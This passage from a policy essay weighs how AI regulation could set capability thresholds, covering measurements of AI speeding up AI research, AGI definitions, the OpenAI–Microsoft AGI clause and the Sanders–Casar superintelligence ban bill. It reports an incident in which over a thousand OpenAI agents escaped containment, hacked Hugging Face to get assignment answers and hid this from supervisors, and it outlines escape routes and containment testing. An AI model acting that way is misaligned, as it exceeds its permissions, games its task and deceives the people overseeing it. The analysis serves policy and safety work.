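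The rules also determine which incidents a regulator hears about. California's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a materially increased catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that exposed a few datasets. A regulator who wants to learn about unforeseen harms should accept reports of minor and puzzling incidents, although she would then have to read many useless ones.

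Neither method helps much when the first instance of a harm is already a disaster. A new kind of fraud will probably hurt a few hundred people before it hurts a million, but an unforeseen biological accident might not be preceded by smaller ones.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated AI research doesn't hurt anyone directly, but it could make other risks worse, as Anterola and colleagues explain. Defences may not keep up with threats from newer models, and those models may be harder to understand, which raises the risk of losing control of them. If AI progress doubled in speed, a hospital that replaces its servers every four years would face eight years' worth of new attack methods between replacements.

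Nobody knows what numbers to enter in the expected-harm formula for automated research, because it has never happened and could contribute to almost any disaster. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure how fast AI is improving and compare that rate with an earlier trend.

The companies already define their thresholds by speed. OpenAI's refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to twice the expected rate of progress, with AI itself plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Google DeepMind's describes progress only as "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

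Anterola and colleagues show that the first two can produce the same extra progress. A company that moves at double speed for a year makes 24 months of progress in 12, a gain of 12 months. One that moves at five times the usual speed for three months makes 15 months of progress in 3, also a gain of 12. They chose the fivefold version as the common minimum because a model would need more advanced abilities to trigger it.

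They measure speed with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks:

rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / years between releases

Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 points on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, compared with about 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate increased by a factor of 2.66, well short of five.

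But on this calculation, Anthropic's rate of 2.66 was already above the rate of two in its own threshold, although a comparison of two releases is noisy and can't show how much of the speed came from AI. The common threshold could also miss a company that moved at double speed for years, gaining 12 months every year.

The measure also necessarily lags, because each new model's score reflects research that people did before they had that model to help them. Once they start using the model, progress may speed up again before the next score.

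### The evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The best outside evidence on whether this is already happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's researchers interviewed roughly 15 employees during their 11-week assessment, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

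The factor of two is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A year's work would yield about five extra weeks of progress at 1.1 and almost two extra years at 2.9. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may have sped up messier work less.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. So the public has METR's judgement but can't check much of the reasoning behind it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the redacted parts include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

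If AI has doubled overall progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. They still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress alongside larger training runs. Doubling the total would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

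speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithmic progress)²

This gives a factor of four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra suggests that the true figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of around twelve. These reports are weak evidence, since people are bad at estimating their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

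Anthropic's position changed within a few months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

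On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

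Anthropic's policy allows this because it applies when the company observes or expects a doubling. A trigger based on expectations can give the company more time to prepare. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and a company that would rather not cross a threshold can lower its forecast.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He was describing AI systems that help scientists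 design, train and debug their successors.

These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI could then be a major reason for its progress even though the trend line stays straight. The two companies also track progress with different internal indexes, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gap between a doubling and no speed-up is due to the research and how much to the measurement.

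## When does policy still need a general threshold?

Some people want a general threshold because faster AI progress would leave officials less time to respond after a test finds a particular dangerous ability. Others want one because they think the worst dangers come from many abilities working together, or because a ban or treaty has to specify what nobody may build.

### Many ways out

The hospital gang has a few well-known ways into a network, and a tester can check most of them. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control may have many more. It could steal an engineer's password, persuade a contractor to copy a file, rent servers with money it earned online, or do something nobody has thought of.

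Suppose there are 20 such ways out and each works 5% of the time. If they are independent and the system can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 64%. If testers find and block one, the chance falls only to 62%. A system that can hack but do little else might have only two ways out, and so a 10% chance of escaping.

The numbers are invented, but they show how generality could be dangerous in itself. A more skilful system is more likely to succeed by any one route to harm, but generality increases the number of routes it can try. With enough autonomy, it can keep trying them without a person directing each step.

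The break-in at Hugging Face had some of these features. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A hacking test on a single agent wouldn't have measured this coordination.

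However, the incident weakens the case for setting the threshold at AGI, because it happened nearly two months before OpenAI's president suggested that one of the company's models might be AGI. A threshold based on generality and autonomy would have helped only if it was much lower than most definitions of AGI, and nobody has shown how much lower it would need to be.

Testers could also test for escape directly, by putting a thousand agents in a realistic copy of the company's systems, giving them a reason to get out, and seeing whether any do. This tests abilities in combination, and nobody has to list the escape routes in advance. It can still miss some routes, because the copy won't include every contractor and forgotten server at the real company.

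### Acting before the ability appears

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a reason to think dangerous abilities could arrive with little warning. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, who would then help build even better AI researchers. GovAI thinks this could compress years of progress into months or less. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic gave a similar warning in September and urged governments to act.

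If AI made a year's worth of progress every month, an official who needed six months to confirm a test result, write a rule and hear objections would finish six years' worth of progress later. Even during a 45-day emergency order, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, every company the order didn't cover would make a year and a half's worth of progress.

If this is right, governments should act before the most dangerous abilities appear, so the argument from speed mostly supports choosing an early trigger. It doesn't support waiting for AGI, which could easily come later than those abilities. The acceleration would come from automated AI research, a specific ability that an official can watch for without a theory of general intelligence.

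Treaties are harder to write without a general category. The United States and China don't need a treaty to agree that nobody should shut down hospitals, but if they want to stop each other from building an uncontrollable system, they have to describe that system in terms an inspector can check, preferably before anybody has built it.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he rejects the idea of a single human level of intelligence. People differ enormously at any kind of mental work, and an AI system can be far better than them at some kinds and far worse at others.

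He uses several grades instead. "Human-competitive" AI does a broad range of tasks at an average human level, and "expert-competitive" AI does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. This standard describes what a large group of the best experts could do together, so no one person could meet it. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI.

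Aguirre reads the A in AGI as "autonomous" and sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes AGI the same way. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is excellent at that one task, but it does nothing until somebody runs it. A self-driving car acts on its own but can't draft a contract. A system with all three properties could do the work of its own supervisors, while a system that lacks one still needs people to supply what is missing, which gives them a chance to stop it.

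According to Aguirre, full AGI could analyse every patient's data, read every new medical paper and schedule the staff at several research hospitals at once. The same abilities could let it hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims simultaneously for a crime syndicate.

The definition gives a reason for concern, but an inspector can't easily apply it. For example, it is hard to say how autonomous a coding agent is if it works alone for two days and then asks a question. Developers also can't measure any of the three properties in a model they haven't trained yet. This is why Aguirre pairs the definition with limits on computing. A company can count operations in advance, and computing on this scale requires large buildings full of specialised chips, which are easier for an inspector to find than an algorithm.

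He proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training, ten times the level at which the American laws start to apply. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion active parameters would reach the cap after about 167 trillion tokens. He also wants to limit the operations per second a system may use when it runs. UK AISI's finding that models can do more when testers let them use more tokens supports this second limit.

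Like every compute threshold, the cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could stay under the cap and still train a model that would have taken nine times as much computing two years earlier. Someone would have to keep lowering the cap, and would need a way to judge how far. Aguirre's three properties could help with that judgement, even if they are too vague for an inspector to apply.

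### Putting a number on generality

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to make the general category more precise by proposing "Levels of AGI". An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The scheme rates narrow and general systems separately. The paper classed the protein-folding program AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system and that year's ChatGPT as an emerging general one.

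A lawmaker could write "general" and "90th percentile of skilled adults" into a statute, which would be clearer than "human-level". But "Levels of AGI" requires a general system to reach a given level on most of a wide range of tasks, and it doesn't settle which tasks to use. A company and a regulator could agree on every score but disagree about which tasks count, and therefore about the system's level.

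*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues, fills that gap. It compares systems with a well-educated adult, using a list of abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. Each of ten domains is worth ten points, and a system would need all 100 to count as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
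| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gives GPT-5's total as 58%, but the domain scores add up to 57%. Either way, the total more than doubled between the two models, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. The newsletter calls this a form of amnesia, because a model has to relearn its context in every interaction.

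These scores predate the models that broke into Zero Energy, so they don't show how close the best systems of late 2026 are to AGI. The method is more useful than the scores because it identifies exactly which abilities a model lacks, which a claim that AGI is "close" does not.

The total would still make a strange legal threshold. A model could reach 90% by scoring nine out of ten in every domain, or by scoring zero for storing new memories and full marks in everything else, and those two models would be good at very different kinds of work. None of the ten domains measures hacking, virology or a model's tendency to ignore instructions. The official could use the score to track progress, but she would still have to test the model for the hospital attack.

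A few months earlier, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks had argued against basing policy on AGI. The two positions are reasonably compatible, because the proposal sets out to standardise the term and measure the remaining gap, and a researcher can want that without wanting the measurement to trigger policy. The new definition also addresses one of his complaints, because none of its ten domains is physical, so a system wouldn't have to fold clothes to qualify. But a system could gain a dangerous ability long before it reached 100%.

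However, once a respected group publishes a percentage, a legislature may put it into law because it is convenient. Companies would then have a reason to train models for the tests, or to keep a model just below the legal threshold, at 89% for example, by leaving its memory weak.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for almost seven years to do business under terms that included an AGI threshold. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would cover only pre-AGI technology.

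A government might share the clause's purpose. OpenAI had promised in its charter that AGI would benefit all of humanity, and the clause stopped an investor from automatically gaining control of the most powerful system. But the charter defined AGI vaguely, which left lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft much room to dispute whether a system qualified. OpenAI also had a financial interest in AGI being declared early, while Microsoft would benefit from a later declaration.

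Leaked documents later suggested that the companies had agreed on a sum of money, which Keep the Future Human gives as $100 billion in revenue and press reports at the time gave as $100 billion in profits. The difference is considerable, because a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money. Neither version measures what a system can do. A popular shopping assistant might earn that much with little scientific ability, and a system that helped people design viruses might earn nothing.

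OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal in October 2025. According to their joint announcement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The declaration would also have less effect, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models from after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

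A panel was a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, but the announcement didn't specify which definition or tests it would use. Putting experts on a panel doesn't settle their disagreement about what AGI is. In April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with fixed dates. The revenue share now runs to 2030 and the licence to 2032, whatever OpenAI has built by then.

This is decent evidence that AGI makes a poor trigger when a lot of money depends on it. Both companies understood the technology, had excellent lawyers and could amend the definition at any time, yet they chose a fixed date instead. It's weaker evidence about public policy, since they may have had other commercial reasons to change the deal. A government also can't copy their solution, because a date works for dividing revenue but doesn't determine when a model becomes dangerous to hospitals.

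Five months later, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society counted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA among those who said AGI had arrived. Axios gave a more cautious account of Brockman's remark, reporting that he said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel, and Microsoft's revenue would have depended on the answer. That clause was gone by September, so an executive could call a system AGI without contractual consequences.

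The remarks had no obvious legal consequences either, because none of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois depends on whether a system is AGI. OpenAI's November rating of GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" mattered more, because tighter safeguards came with it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On the day Astra came out, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would impose prison sentences based on a general category of AI. They introduced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23, and its full text is public as S. 5493. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early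 January unless it passes first.

The bill has four tests:

| Test | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The system exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Permanent ban |
| The system can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| The system shows any "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
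| The system took 10²⁵ or more operations to train | Pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules |

The bill's first test, the general one, is close to a definition of AGI, although the bill's title refers to superintelligence. The test was even broader in the summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That version covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the version they introduced requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains.

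That change of wording could decide whether a model is legal. GPT-5 scored nine or ten points in three of the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. A prosecutor could argue that three domains are a broad range, but not that they are most of the ten.

GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to judge because the available descriptions of the test don't settle which human to compare it with. It would probably beat an average adult at most tasks that involve text, mathematics or code, but it wouldn't equal the best professionals in every field. The result also depends on how people count the domains. A model that beats people at reading, writing, mathematics and coding but loses at vision, hearing and memory wins in four of seven domains, which is a majority. If reading and writing count as one domain, the same model wins in three of six, which is only half.

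That kind of ambiguity is acceptable in academic work but more serious in a criminal law. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer might reasonably want to know before a training run whether "most" includes hearing. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

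The second test, the event limb, describes an event that is almost the largest possible. Nothing public suggests that Astra could disempower humanity. Its success on Zero Energy shows that it can break into one simulated network with no human defenders, which falls far short of that. But nobody can test this directly, and there is no accepted substitute. A system's chances would also depend on whether it started with a locked-down laptop or with control of a data centre and a large bank account.

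The September summary made this condition easier to meet by counting "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as disempowerment. A model that could break into a few federal agencies might arguably undermine the government. If a court accepted that reading, the same phrase would cover both human extinction and a month of disruption at the tax office.

The third test would probably decide most cases. Reason reports that the bill lists six precursor characteristics, which it defines as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that a system with any one of them would be illegal. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own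 functions.

The sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", another of the listed traits, and can automate research to build smarter AI. So by their own account, a model like Astra would be illegal on the day the bill took effect, even if it did not exceed people in most domains. The ban on possession could also apply to a hospital's security team that used the model to find weak points in the hospital's own security. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could let that team keep the model.

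The best-known attempt to ban AI by its general level would therefore ban today's models mainly for specific abilities. It defines those abilities more broadly than state laws define harmful events, because it doesn't specify an actor, scale or probability. For example, a ban on systems that can deceive humans, read literally, might cover a poker program that bluffs.

The fourth test is the easiest to apply. The pause would almost certainly cover the successors to Astra and every other frontier model, because companies already train such models with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies would then need a charter from the new department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. This test is a kind of general threshold, though it measures the computation used in training rather than the system's ability.

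Some people who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country, although he wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

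Casar later called for a narrower bill. In November, Reason reports, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. It would ban one named milestone, much as Toner recommends. But his earlier bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A lawmaker would have to decide whether the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as illegal self-improvement or as ordinary work with good tools.

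### Banning an outcome

A year earlier, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez had warned about definitions like the bill's second test. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), she objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. If a law identifies the forbidden system by its outcome, a court can't be sure that a company broke the law until the outcome occurs, and after extinction there would be no court. She wants the law to forbid specific features that make the outcome possible, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

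Other laws already work this way. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data. American export law punishes a company that supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever the company's purpose.

Hernandez's post replies to TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, which asks whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem, given that courts routinely use fuzzy definitions. Hernandez answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about an uncontrollable AI system. She also expects companies to treat a vague ban as they treat tax law, by paying lawyers to find out how close they can get to breaking it. A ban that companies avoided 80% of the time would be of little use.

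She takes nuclear agreements as her model because they use quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These examples are less like bans than she suggests. International inspectors use the 8 and 25 kg figures to decide how much missing material would be alarming, since it might be enough for a bomb. The missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines. Governments therefore use the numbers mostly to decide when to investigate or refuse a sale, rather than to define a crime. This makes the comparison more useful for AI, where a threshold can be imperfect if it only starts an inspection.

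Officials can assess whether a model could shut down a hospital network before it is released, so the objection that event-based assessment comes too late is only partly right. It does apply to a rule that punishes the developer only after a shutdown, when it is too late to help the patients. California's definition of catastrophic risk is also forward-looking, because it refers to a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to an incident.

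The official still has to prove that a system could cause the harm, and Hernandez has a point that this can be hard to verify. Outsiders can check whether a model broke into a test network, but they can't check in the same way whether it adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic that has never happened. If the law makes the official prove that added risk before she can act, she may be unable to act until the epidemic occurs. Lawmakers can avoid this by working backwards from the harm to an ability that testers can measure, and making that ability the legal trigger. The same objection counts against definitions of AGI that depend on its effects, such as a transformation as large as the industrial revolution.

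This method works well for hacking because the steps of an attack are known and easy to simulate. It is much harder to apply to loss of control because researchers don't agree on which abilities an escape would require, so there is no reliable calculation to run backwards. A government that takes the danger seriously can't wait for one. It has better reasons here than anywhere else to use a crude general measure, such as training compute combined with how long a system can work alone, to trigger inspections and containment tests.

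Hernandez predicted that policymakers would default to a compute threshold unless someone gave them a better definition, and that companies would then work around the threshold. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill begins at 10²⁵ operations, which supports the first half of her prediction.
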